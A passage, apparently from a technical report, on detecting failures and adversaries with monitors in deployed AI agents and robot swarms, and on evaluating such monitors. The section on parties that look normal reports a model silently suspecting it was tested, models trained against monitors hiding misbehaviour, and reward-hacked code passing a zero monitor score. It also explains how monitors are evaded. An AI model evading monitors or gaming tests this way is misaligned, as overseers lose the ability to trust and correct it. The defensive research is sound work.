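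The rates are also somewhat higher than a team could expect in deployment, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly by how well each one detected the known harmful shift. They also counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10%. A team can check its false alarm rate before deployment, but it cannot tune a monitor to a shift it has not seen.

In a test on hospital records, a model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no performance on patients admitted up to 2021, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. Methods that measure only how much the inputs have changed often raised alarms for the same years. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, performance fell and D3M detected the change.

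Nguyen and colleagues say on a web page about the method that it does not yet work for models that classify by following a prompt, because it depends on the special final layer. It therefore cannot yet be used with most LLM judges and agents.

A few labels can make up for some of these weaknesses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that uses predictions in place of most labels and corrects the predictions' bias with a small set of true labels. Suppose the predictions imply an error rate of 6% across 10,000 cases. People check 200 of those cases and find an error rate of 9%, while the predictions for the same 200 implied 5%. Adding the 4-point difference to the original 6% gives an estimate of 10%. Recent labels can also show that the correct answers have changed, which D3M cannot detect.

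### Comparing a robot with its neighbours

Robots in a swarm can also use evidence from their neighbours, because a shortage of objects affects every robot nearby, while a fault usually affects only one. Lau therefore had each robot compare its results with its neighbours'.

One of Lau's examples follows a healthy robot through 21 periods of 250 seconds as objects become scarce. A fixed threshold of 2.6 objects raises 11 false alarms. Comparing the robot with its own recent past raises three. Comparing it with the other nine robots raises none, although this method raises one false alarm for each of two other robots.

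Both comparisons use Dixon's Q, which is the gap between a reading and the closest other reading, divided by the range of all the readings. In one period the robot collects one object, after collecting two in each of the previous three periods. In the comparison with its own past, the gap and the range are both 1, so Q is 1 and the robot raises an alarm. The other robots collect between two and four objects in the same period. In the comparison with them, the gap is still 1 but the range is 3, so Q is 0.33, below the limit.

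*Adaptive data-driven error detection in swarm robotics with statistical classifiers* (Lau, Bate and colleagues, 2011) tested this approach more fully. Robots within two metres of one another shared the number of objects they collected, the energy they used and the distance they travelled. The best of five statistical tests estimated how common each value was among the neighbours. When one robot's wheels slowed to 30% of normal speed, this test typically detected the fault within one period and kept flagging it. Its false alarm rate was 5.6% with a steady supply of objects and 9.3% with a varying one. Detection was much worse for wheels at 60% of normal speed, and much slower for wheels that took more than about 500 seconds to slow to a stop.

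To reduce communication, Lau and colleagues also tried a version in which a robot consulted its neighbours only if a reading looked unusual compared with its own last five normal readings. False alarm rates fell to 0.3% and 1.6%, because a reading now had to look unusual in both comparisons. But in a few of the 20 runs, the robot missed the first faulty reading and added it to its own baseline, so later faulty readings looked normal. Consulting the neighbours at least every five periods largely solved this, but raised the false alarm rates to 3.4% and 5.9%.

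These results come from simulations with one faulty robot among ten identical ones. In a real warehouse, robots in a corner with a slippery floor could look faulty to neighbours on dry ground.

### Detecting wear before it becomes a failure

Comparing neighbours is harder when every robot is wearing out, since none is fully healthy. O'Keeffe simulated this in swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots whose motors and sensors deteriorated at different rates.

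In O'Keeffe's model, power use shows motor wear much earlier than speed does. A motor's condition falls from 1 towards 0 as it wears. By 0.8, the motor draws about 28% more power than when new, but the robot has lost only about 4% of its speed, because the extra power compensates for the wear. By 0.6, the robot has lost about a quarter of its speed.

O'Keeffe's detector looks for patterns in each robot's speed, turning and power use. A pattern's score rises while the robot keeps producing it, and falls if other robots produce it too. The detector flags a robot as faulty when the score of one of its patterns passes a limit. In a test with ten robots, it typically flagged motors at a condition of 0.63.

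This is early enough for a robot to drive back to base for maintenance. Returning generally worked best at a condition between 0.6 and 0.8. Robots that went back sooner spent too much time travelling, and those that went later worked slowly and had trouble getting back.

In ten of 11 set-ups, swarms using this detector collected at least 64% more when they sent worn robots to base than when they shut them down on the spot. This comparison is biased towards returning to base, because the detector raises alarms early and each robot that shuts down becomes an obstacle. O'Keeffe therefore also compared returning to base with shutting robots down at the best possible moment, assuming perfect detection. Against that baseline, returning to base ranged from 16% worse to 50% better in the same ten set-ups. It did badly in the eleventh, where five robots had to stay in contact with one another but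 were too few to do so.

### Deciding when the baseline may move

O'Keeffe distinguishes maintenance at fixed intervals from maintenance when a machine needs it. Teams have a similar choice about when to update a baseline.

*Scheduled recalibration* is the simplest policy. A team might reset the baseline to current values every 30 days. This deals with harmless changes but hides any drift too slow to cross the limit within one interval. With a limit of 3 standard deviations, a drift just below 0.1 standard deviations per day would go undetected and could add up to about 36 standard deviations in a year.

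*Keeping an old reference set* prevents this. The team can recalibrate every month and compare each new baseline with the original. A limit of 6 standard deviations on the difference between them would leave room for harmless changes and still stop the drift after two or three months.

Old data can also help a team tell whether the agent or its tasks have changed. If the team runs a new version of an agent on last year's tasks, with the same tools, any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the agent. If the old version behaves unusually on this month's tasks, the tasks have probably changed. A team can use a fixed test course in the same way for a robot. The old tasks gradually become less like current ones, though, so the team also needs to add recent tasks.

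*Rerunning discovery* after a model update takes more work than recalibration, but recalibration only moves the thresholds of existing metrics, so it cannot help if a metric no longer responds to failures. To rerun discovery, the team has to either inject faults into the new version or collect new failed and healthy runs, then score all the candidate metrics again. Until the team has enough runs, people need to review more runs directly. Rerunning discovery is probably worth the extra work for a major update. For a small one, the team could first check whether the existing metrics still detect a few injected faults.

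*Human approval* can keep the baseline from absorbing a failure. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log D3M's alarms for periodic review by data stewards or governance committees, who could decide to retrain the model or audit it more closely. Requiring approval for every small change would soon overwhelm reviewers, so a team could let the baseline move freely within 2 standard deviations of the last approved value. With the drift of 0.14 per step, the alarm would come at step 36. It would come at step 22 with a frozen baseline and never with an unrestricted one. The new floor would still cause only six alarms.

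Whether a reviewer should approve a change in normal operation depends on how well the change is explained. If all the robots slowed down on the day the warehouse replaced its floor, the reviewer has a good reason to accept the new speed. But someone should inspect the motors before anyone accepts a slowdown that has gone on for months without a known cause.

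## When the monitored party has reason to look normal

A monitor's detection rate on faults is a poor guide to how often it would catch an adversary, because an adversary can adapt to the monitor. A worn motor slows a robot down whether or not anyone records its speed, but a thief who has reprogrammed a warehouse robot can find out what the monitor records and keep those signals normal.

An AI model may also notice that it is being watched. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing. The model did not mention this suspicion in its written reasoning, and Anthropic's researchers found it only by examining the model's internals. OpenAI considers models' reasoning generally easy to monitor now, but warns that this could change if agents learn to alter their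 reasoning when they know it is monitored.

### How a good metric stops working

In the simplest case, the monitored party imitates normal behaviour. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated robots that pool their estimates of how much of a floor is white. An existing defence ignores any estimate more than 10 percentage points away from the shared one. When dishonest robots joined a healthy swarm and always reported 0%, the swarm still reached the correct figure of 25%. But the limit was public, and dishonest robots that kept their reports within it pulled the shared estimate towards zero.

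An adversary can also influence the data that define normal. When half the founding robots were dishonest, they drove the shared estimate towards zero from the start. The defence then rejected the correct estimates of honest robots that joined later. Slow drift can shift an adaptive baseline in a similar way.

Finally, developers can train a system against the metric, for example by penalising a model whenever a monitor flags it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that such training can hide misbehaviour without removing it.

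After such training, a low monitor score is weak evidence of good behaviour. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) rewarded a language model for writing programs that passed a visible test. The model could cheat by writing a program that worked only for that test. They also penalised it using one of two versions of a monitor, which had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73 before this training. They trained the model three times with each version, changing only the random seed. The median monitor score at the end was zero in all six runs, but hidden tests showed that the model cheated in 9% to 16% of its attempts in three runs and in 88% to 94% in the other three.

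### A limit for every monitor

However good its algorithm, a monitor cannot detect a difference that the recorded signals do not contain. Let P be the distribution of records from normal runs and Q the distribution of records from harmful ones. The total variation distance between them, which also appeared in the proofs about D3M, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of records:

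TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)|, over all sets of records A

Now let A be the set of records that a monitor flags. Its detection rate d is Q(A), and its false alarm rate f is P(A). Therefore

d − f = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

Using a monitor that makes some decisions at random is equivalent to choosing at random among monitors with fixed rules. The limit holds for each of those monitors, so it also holds for their average, which completes the proof. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same limit to programs meant to recognise AI-written text.

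If the distance is 0.05, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% can detect at most 6% of harmful runs. In the service with a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful, the monitor would catch fewer than one a day on average.

The monitor may not detect even 6% of harmful runs. Suppose robots enter a storeroom in 20% of normal runs and 25% of harmful ones, and the records show no other difference. The distance is again 0.05, but a monitor that flags every storeroom visit has a false alarm rate of 20%. To lower that rate to 1%, it must flag only one visit in 20, chosen at random, and it then detects 1.25% of harmful runs. It could detect 6% at that rate only if some record appeared in 6% of harmful runs and 1% of normal ones.

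Watching the same robot for longer can help a lot. If every run by a dishonest robot is harmful and the runs are independent, the distance in the storeroom example grows to about 0.45 over 100 runs and 0.94 over 1,000. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if the two distributions differ at all, the distance approaches 1 as independent observations accumulate. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that estimates the distance for any number of independent observations to within a constant factor. But an adversary who needs only one harmful run provides only one observation, and if the harmful records match normal ones exactly, the distance stays at zero.

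### Adding a signal that is hard to control

An additional signal can raise the limit, whereas a better algorithm can only bring a monitor closer to it. Suppose the reprogrammed robot carries stolen goods out of the warehouse and writes a perfectly normal log, so the distance between its logs and honest ones is zero. The owners then install a scale at the exit, which registers excess weight in 70% of the thefts and 1% of normal trips. This raises the distance to at least 0.69. The robot can falsify its log with almost no effort, but to get past the scale it may have to leave goods behind.

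Mahran (2026) proves a general version of this in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. If someone checks the channels against one another, a party that controls one channel can hide only what the channels it cannot influence fail to distinguish. An added monitor helps only if it separates cases that no existing monitor separates, so a second copy of the robot's log would not help.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) compares giving language models better information with giving them better instructions. The models read a conversation and decided whether an assistant had given a customer someone else's data. In one version, the leaked value looked just like one that could be the customer's own, and all nine models performed at chance. Asking them to imagine how the assistant would have replied if other customers' data had been different left accuracy at 50%. When Xu actually ran the request again with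 those data changed, and gave the models a rule for comparing the replies, accuracy rose to 90%.

In another version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program got every case right, but the models averaged only 59%. Telling them to check the value's type raised their average to 84%. When a monitor is this far below the accuracy its existing signals allow, improving it may take less work than adding a signal.

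Extra signals can also cause false alarms. When the models compared only the requested value across the two runs, they missed almost all leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared everything, they caught 90% of those leaks but flagged 76% of the clean conversations, because the wording of a reply varies from run to run.

### Finding hostile robots without examples

Because an adversary can change tactics, a monitor trained on known attacks may miss new ones. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) trained their monitor on normal behaviour only. Their robots spread out to watch an area. Every three seconds the robots share their positions, and each heads for the best place to watch the part of the area closest to it. A hostile robot that settles in one spot drives the others away, so they cannot see what happens there.

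The researchers trained a neural network on 37,249 movements from 350 simulated tasks. The network estimates the probability density p of each movement, given the shape of the area and the positions of all the robots. This context matters because driving into a corner is normal unless another robot is already covering it.

Wenger and colleagues compared three criteria for deciding whether a robot was hostile:

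- **Any unlikely movement.** The monitor flags a robot as soon as one movement falls below a threshold. If 5% of normal movements do so independently, a normal robot that makes 50 movements has a 92% chance of a false alarm.
- **The number of unlikely movements.** The monitor flags a robot if a normal one would probably not have made that many. With the same 5%, six out of 50 are enough. But this criterion treats a slightly unlikely movement and an almost impossible one alike.
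- **The average log-likelihood.** The monitor computes (1/n) Σ log p for a robot's n movements so far and flags the robot if the result is below a threshold. A single almost impossible movement can be enough.

They simulated five hostile strategies 1,000 times each, from driving straight to the target to more covert approaches. Only the average kept false alarms below the intended 5% of normal robots, and it detected at least 80% of the hostile robots of every type. In a swarm of 20 with one hostile robot, an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would mean that slightly more than half of the flagged robots were normal.

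The researchers also ran 206 trials with groups of three to five real robots. Although the network was trained only on simulations, the results were similar, with slightly lower detection rates. Detection was less reliable for a robot that reported false positions, because its reports contained only one odd movement, and the smaller arena made that movement smaller.

Looking normal can prevent a hostile robot from achieving its goal. For one strategy, the detection rate was 88% overall but 96% among robots that achieved it. In another case, a hostile robot happened to start so well placed that it could hold its target while moving almost normally, so the monitor had little to detect.

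These results are encouraging, but each run had only one hostile robot, and none of the strategies adapted to the network's scores. An opponent who had studied the monitor might do better. The monitor also relied entirely on the positions that robots reported. In the hardware experiments, cameras tracked the robots' true positions, so checking the reports against them could have exposed the false ones directly.

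### Why voting needs an honest majority

Robots can also vote on which neighbours to exclude, but dishonest robots vote too. If f of n robots are dishonest, the honest ones can outvote them only if n − f > f, which requires at least 2f + 1 robots. A dishonest majority can protect its own members, expel everyone else, and mislead the cross-regulation model.

The requirement is stricter when votes can arrive late. The swarm cannot wait for all n votes, because the f dishonest robots may never send theirs, so it has to decide after receiving n − f. The missing votes may all belong to slow honest robots, in which case f of the votes received are dishonest. The honest votes are then a majority only if n − 2f > f, which requires at least 3f + 1 robots. Bouzid, Potop-Butucaru and Tixeuil (2009), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Convergence in Oblivious Robot Networks*, reach the same two numbers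 for robots that have to meet at one point on a line. Their algorithm needs 2f + 1 robots if all of them act in step and 3f + 1 if only some act at a time.

Accidental faults also reduce the safety margin. The 12 robots in *Swarm Oracle* (2025) can tolerate four attackers, but when four are present, an accidental fault in a fifth robot can delay agreement or contribute to a wrong decision.

A majority offers little protection if an adversary can keep adding robots. Zakir and colleagues let a swarm remove any robot that appeared on at least half of the voters' lists of suspects. They started with 12 honest robots, then added many dishonest ones. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, the dishonest robots voted out all the honest ones. Dishonest robots still grew to 80% of the swarm when newcomers needed ten valid estimates, but later fell below a third because the honest robots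 could expel most newcomers before they gained a vote. The recovery was easier because no dishonest robots joined in the last 15 minutes. The swarm also expelled some honest robots.

*Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots (evolved version)* (2023) describes methods that examine the radio signals carrying robots' messages. If two robots' signals are too similar, one robot may be posing as both. This physical evidence does not depend on what the messages say, so it can help even when most of the robots are malicious.

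### Defences against adaptation

Keeping a metric out of training preserves an independent check. Zhou and Tao's hidden tests provided such a check, revealing cheating that the penalised score no longer showed. But this separation can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, at least the second such incident. Developers can also train against a metric indirectly, by repeatedly changing the training until a model scores well on it.

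*Holding a metric in reserve* goes further, because the team doesn't use it for routine alarms either and so gives an adversary no feedback. But if the team expels a robot that only the reserve metric flagged, whoever controls the robot may work out why and so discover the metric. It therefore makes sense to keep several reserve metrics based on different signals, and to test them occasionally on injected faults in case they have stopped working.

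*Random audits* are useful against repeated misbehaviour. If auditors examine a random 2% of runs in depth and always recognise misbehaviour, they have a 2% chance of catching an adversary who misbehaves in one run, a 64% chance if it misbehaves in 50 runs, and a 90% chance if it misbehaves in 114. Auditors should select runs only after the runs have finished, so that an adversary can't behave well only when an audit is coming. Audits offer little protection against a single disastrous act, which a team has to block before it happens.

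*Robust baselines* limit the influence of dishonest data. Suppose eight robots report that a delivery takes 20 seconds and three dishonest ones report 100. The average is 42 seconds, but the median is still 20. If six of the 11 robots were dishonest and reported 100, the median would be 100 too. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) points out that a leading method, which discards outliers, requires the number of dishonest robots to be known in advance. If that number is F, each robot also needs 2F + 1 neighbours, which is impractical when F is large.

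*Independent data sources* are probably the strongest of these defences because they can raise the limit on detection. But they may need new hardware and raise privacy concerns, and they may be less independent than they appear. If the exit scale and the robot's log both pass through a server that the thief controls, the thief can alter both.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The robots that exploited a public limit show why a team might keep its metrics secret. Zakir and colleagues responded by letting each voting robot apply its own criteria, which the others cannot see. Reserve metrics also depend on secrecy.

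But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Xu asked two leading language models to check an earlier version of the test about leaked data, and both approved it. A simple statistical check showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which gave the monitors an unintended clue and invalidated three of Xu's findings. If a secret metric had a similar flaw, outsiders could not find it, and people wrongly flagged by the metric would struggle to challenge the result. The metric might also leak without the team knowing, and the team would then trust alarms that an adversary had learned to avoid.

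A reasonable compromise is to publish the kinds of signals recorded, the method for choosing metrics and the measured error rates, but keep exact thresholds, reserve metrics and the selection of audits private. Outside testers could examine the private details in confidence. The team should be ready to replace anything private that leaks, and rely as much as possible on signals like the exit scale, which remains useful even if the thief knows about it.

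## Testing methods meant for unknown failures

Measuring a monitor's false alarm rate requires only healthy runs, but measuring its detection rate requires failures that somebody has already found and labelled. This is a problem for any method meant to find unknown failures, because a labelled failure is a known one. Every test of detection therefore uses a substitute for unknown failures, and the meaning of a good result depends on which substitute was used.

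### Substitutes for an unknown failure

The simplest substitute for an unknown failure is a known kind that researchers withhold while they build the monitor, as in leave-one-fault-out testing. They can repeat the test as often as they like and measure both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. But they know which kind of failure they withheld, and this can influence the signals they record and the candidate metrics they list.

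In a *blind rediscovery*, such as Hodoscope's on SWE-bench, the method gets the records of a real case but no description of what went wrong. This can show how much reading the method would have saved. However, people had already found every such case by other means, so the test leaves out the failures that are hardest to notice. The test also isn't blind if the method relies on a language model whose training data includes reports of the case.

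Testing on natural failures avoids the question of whether injected ones are realistic, but natural failures can be scarce, as Dubey found. The labels are also incomplete, because a run is labeled healthy if nobody noticed its failure. A monitor that correctly flags that run then appears to have raised a false alarm.

The most convincing evidence is a new finding that someone later confirms, like the copied code in Commit0. One such case proves that a method can find an unknown failure, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many failures remain.

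Two independent searches of the same records can provide a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose one method finds 20 real failures, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second method found half of the first one's failures, so its 15 are probably about half of a total of 30. Together the methods found 25, leaving about 5. If both tend to find the same conspicuous failures, the number left is higher.

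### Counting one hit as a hundred

Lax scoring can spoil a well-designed test. In *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) criticise the use of *point adjustment* in research on detectors that watch several streams of sensor readings. With this method, if a monitor flags any moment of a failure, researchers count every moment of that failure as detected. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives the rationale that a single alert during a failure may be enough for people to react in time.

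Suppose a monitor flags 5% of moments at random. If a failure lasts 100 moments, the probability that the monitor misses all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so it "detects" 99.4% of such failures. In a recording of 10,000 moments with five of these failures, its average results would be roughly as follows.

| | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without point adjustment | 5% | 5% | 0.05 |
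| With point adjustment | 99.4% | 51% | 0.68 |

Precision rises because the adjustment increases the number of correct flags from 25 to 497, while the number of false flags stays at 475. Longer failures make the effect stronger. If the 500 failing moments formed a single failure, a monitor that flagged 1% of moments at random would have an F1 score of about 0.91.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores could appear to match the state of the art in this way. On most of their benchmark datasets, random scores ranked first with point adjustment and last without it, according to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024). Kim and colleagues also found that an untrained model did about as well as existing methods even without the adjustment. *Detecting the Undetectable*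 (2026) still reports point-adjusted scores alongside stricter ones, but warns that the point-adjusted scores can overestimate performance.

One stricter version, PA%K, applies the adjustment only if the monitor flags at least K% of a failure. With K at 20, the random monitor would almost never qualify, but neither would a good monitor that raised one correct alarm at the start of each failure and then stopped. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another version, which counts a failure as detected only if an alarm comes within the failure's first few moments. With a limit of ten moments, the random monitor's detection rate falls from 99.4% to 40%.

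If one alarm per failure is enough, researchers can count failures instead of moments and report false alarms separately. The random monitor then detects all five failures, but 475 of its 500 alarms are false, so it is clearly a poor monitor.

### Tuning the threshold on the answers

The other habit is *threshold leakage*, choosing a threshold using the test's own labels. Suppose three failing robots in a test average 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 metres per second, and the slowest healthy robot averages 0.76. A threshold of 0.75 gives a perfect score, but only someone who knew which robots were failing would have chosen it. A team that set its threshold from separate healthy data might have chosen 0.68 and missed all three.

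This matters most for unknown failures, because a deployed monitor has no labels for them. *The Threshold Paradox*, by Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi, objects to the same practice in industrial image inspection and adds that standard benchmarks often contain labelling errors.

Banerjee and Gupta built a detector that learns nothing, called AnomalySimpleton, to show how much the two habits can inflate results. According to Paper Notes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, a summary of their paper, the detector computes simple statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation, for a stretch of training data and flags any stretch of test data whose statistics differ by more than a set percentage. The researchers deliberately used the test data to choose the percentage and the length of the stretch. With point adjustment as well, AnomalySimpleton matched or beat trained detectors.

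Labels can also leak through repeated attempts. If researchers run a detector with several random seeds and report only the best result, they have used the test labels to choose it. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, measured this effect on the scores that replaced point adjustment. On 250 recordings, each with one anomaly, Lyu checked how often random detectors reached at least 90% of the best score among six real detectors. With a single attempt, random detectors reached that level on at most 11% of recordings under any of the replacement scores.

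Taking the best of 41 attempts raised the figure to 98% for affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alarms near an anomaly, and to 60–64% for scores based on AUROC. For most scores based on precision, it stayed between 6% and 14%. Precision-based scores did less well on one of the other benchmarks, where the figure passed 25% for some of them.

Reporting the best of several attempts can easily inflate AUROC when there are few failures. If a test contains one failing run and many healthy ones, a random monitor is equally likely to place the failing run anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of an AUROC above 0.9. The best of ten attempts has a 65% chance. Precision is much harder to inflate this way, because random flags have a precision close to the share of moments that are anomalous, which was typically 0.34% in Lyu's recordings.

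### A detector for changed relationships

Banerjee and Gupta's benchmarks test detectors on failures they call unknown unknowns, or U2s. The training data contain ordinary anomalies but no U2s, and the test data contain both. They define a U2 narrowly, as a failure that is missing from development and testing and that changes the system's *dynamics*, the rules by which its state develops, without changing the distribution of its readings.

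Suppose a warehouse robot's speed v follows

dv/dt = a u − b v

where u is the motor voltage, a is the strength of the motor and b is friction. A worn bearing raises b, and the robot's controller responds by raising the voltage. If the robot often changes speed and load, both readings may stay within their usual ranges, although the relationship between them has changed.

Banerjee and Gupta's own detector, SPIE-AD, looks for such changes by recovering the coefficients, here a and −b. According to Paper Notes, the software first cuts healthy records into short windows. For each window, it starts with a list of possible terms, such as u, v, v² and uv, and uses *sparse regression* to find an equation with only a few of them.

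Noise makes these first estimates vary from one window to the next, which could be mistaken for a fault. A neural network therefore adjusts each coefficient within a fixed percentage of its first estimate. A solver reconstructs the signals from the adjusted equation, and training continues until the reconstruction is close to the recording.

SPIE-AD then compares the coefficients of each new window, ω, with those of m healthy windows:

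ρ(ω) = (1/m) Σ ωᵢ · ω

The dot means multiplying matching coefficients and adding the results. If the healthy coefficients are all (2, −1), another healthy window scores 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5. If friction rises by half, the coefficients become (2, −1.5) and the score is 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1.5) = 5.5.

SPIE-AD sets the acceptable range from a second set of healthy windows, using *conformal inference*. This method ranks the healthy scores to choose a range that should contain a set share of future healthy scores, such as 95%, whatever their distribution. If the range is 4.8 to 5.2, SPIE-AD flags the robot with the worn bearing. Conformal inference guarantees a limit on false alarms as long as future healthy windows resemble the earlier ones, but it doesn't guarantee that SPIE-AD will detect failures.

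This score can miss a serious fault. If friction rises by half and the motor becomes 12.5% weaker, the coefficients are (1.75, −1.5) and the score is exactly 5. An earlier version of the approach would probably catch this fault, because *Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2024) bases its score on the largest relative change in any one coefficient, which here is 50%.

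### How SPIE-AD performed

Banerjee and Gupta report that existing detectors did much worse on the U2 benchmarks without point adjustment and threshold leakage, and that SPIE-AD beat them on all eight. Six of the benchmarks simulate faults in drones, an aircraft and automated insulin delivery. The other two use real recordings of blocked drug-delivery tubes and epileptic seizures. Paper Notes lists F1 scores without point adjustment for six of the eight.

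| Benchmark | Data | SPIE-AD | Best existing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| F8Stuck | Simulated | 0.920 | 0.803 |
| UAVSimG | Simulated | 0.942 | 0.643 |
| UAVEMA | Simulated | 0.965 | 0.360 |
| AIDCartridge | Simulated | 0.915 | 0.138 |
| Medtronic | Real | 0.700 | 0.579 |
| Epilepsy | Real | 0.690 | 0.331 |

SPIE-AD's lead is large on most of these benchmarks, but its scores are clearly lower on real data. Nearly all the existing detectors fell to almost zero precision and detection when they also had no labelled validation data for setting thresholds. The scores in the table presumably come from versions that kept those labels, which makes SPIE-AD's lead more impressive. But the collapse may be due as much to how the detectors set their thresholds as to a poor ability to recognise failures, since a team can set a threshold from healthy data alone.

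The benchmarks also suit SPIE-AD unusually well because a failure counts as a U2 only if it changes the dynamics, which is what SPIE-AD measures. *Definitional Label Leakage in Aquaculture Water Quality* describes an extreme form of this problem, in which a known formula defines the anomalies and the test measures only how well a detector reconstructs it. SPIE-AD also needs a system that a few equations can describe, so these results provide little evidence about language-model agents.

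The claim that U2s leave the distribution of the data unchanged also needs qualifying. SPIE-AD computes its coefficients from the same records as any other detector, so if the coefficients change, the distribution of whole windows must change too, even if the distribution of individual readings stays the same. This was also true when the robot slipped on oil, and principal component analysis caught that slip easily.

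Banerjee and Gupta report that SPIE-AD also beat existing detectors on six established datasets, again without point adjustment or threshold leakage, so its advantage extends beyond the benchmarks they designed. But some of these datasets come from Yahoo, Numenta and NASA, and Wu and Keogh argue in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* that most recordings in such collections have at least one of four flaws that make published comparisons unreliable.

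The 2024 study shows why a detection rate alone is not enough to judge a monitor. Maity and colleagues simulated failures based partly on past incidents, including a faulty insulin cartridge and the sensor error behind the crashes involving Boeing's MCAS flight software. Their detector caught 30 of 31 simulated errors. A detector that checked the systems' outputs caught none of the 20 insulin and aircraft errors. But they scored only detection, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have caught all 31.

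### Choosing a score

AUROC summarises a whole ranking without a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors early in development. But it gives equal weight to parts of the ranking that nobody will read. The detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate measures performance only on the part a team can use.

Suppose two monitors rank four failing runs and 20 healthy ones, with the most suspicious first. Monitor A puts two healthy runs at the top, then all four failures. Monitor B puts two failures at the top, then ten healthy runs, then the other two failures.

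| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Detection at a 5% false alarm rate | 0% | 50% |
| Detection at a 10% false alarm rate | 100% | 50% |
| Position of the first failure | 3 | 1 |

A has the higher AUROC, but if the team can tolerate only one false alarm among the 20 healthy runs, A is useless and B finds half the failures. If the team can tolerate two, A finds all of them. Before comparing the monitors, the team therefore has to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate.

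Such reversals also happen with real data. *Unraveling the "Anomaly" in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) compares trained and untrained versions of the same neural network on the KPI dataset. With point adjustment, the trained version had the higher F1 score, 0.524 to 0.463. Without it, the untrained version was slightly ahead, 0.229 to 0.212. Even among the scores Lyu recommends, the top-ranked of the six real detectors depended on the choice of score for 63% of the recordings.

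The position of the first failure in the ranking is a suitable measure for a tool that helps people explore records. It has to be compared with the position expected in a random order, because a first failure at position 6 is excellent if one case in 1,000 is a failure but unremarkable if one in six is. The measure also doesn't reflect anything after the first failure, so a second kind of failure could be hundreds of places further down.

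Detection delay also matters for a monitor that has to interrupt a failure. The average delay usually covers only detected failures, so a monitor that catches sudden breakdowns but misses all gradual ones will have a short average delay. The average delay is therefore meaningful only when reported with the detection rate. A better measure is the share of all failures that trigger a timely alarm, as Pramod and colleagues define it.

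### What a credible test would contain

In a credible test, different people would choose the failures and build the monitor. The builders would get healthy data and perhaps examples of some kinds of failure, but whole groups of related failures would stay hidden from them. They would set the metrics, thresholds and main score before anyone ran the monitor on the hidden data. If they used several random seeds, they would report the results for all of them.

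The test would also need many healthy runs, including some under changed but harmless conditions. Dubey's checks raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, but at 95% confidence, the actual rate could still be as high as about 4.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence level, a team would need about 3,000 independent healthy runs without a false alarm.

The results would include simple baselines, such as random alarms, an untrained model and the number of steps in each run. A complicated monitor that can't beat these has probably learned little about failures.

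Finally, the team would try the monitor on current records whose failures are unknown. Reviewers would read a mix of flagged and randomly chosen runs without knowing which were which. If they confirmed problems in 12 of 100 flagged runs and 2 of 100 random ones, reading flagged runs would be about six times as productive as reading random ones. Reviewers would also record whether the team already knew about each kind of problem, because a monitor could achieve this sixfold improvement by finding only familiar failures.

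## What discovered metrics can prove to an overseer

Even a monitor that does well in a credible test produces only numbers and flagged cases. An overseer, such as an auditor, regulator or company board, has to decide what these prove.

### Four conclusions from one number

Suppose a company compares two versions of its coding agent and finds that the newer one more often edits a test after its code has failed that test. The company turns this into a metric, names it "test tampering" and tells its board that the metric flagged 800 of last month's 100,000 runs. The board might draw any of four conclusions, which need very different evidence: that something unusual happened, that the agent tampered with tests, that tampering is rare, or that no serious failures are occurring.

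To show that something unusual happened, the company needs a baseline. A count of 800 flagged runs is unusual if the older version would have produced 200 on the same tasks, but not if it would have produced 780. The board should also ask how many other metrics the company tried, in case this one stands out by chance.

To show that a flagged run was a failure, someone has to read it and judge it against a standard, such as the customer's instructions. An agent can have a good reason to edit a test, for example if the customer asked it to remove the feature the test checks. If reviewers read 100 of the 800 flagged runs, chosen at random, and find tampering in 40, then about 320 of the 800 were failures.

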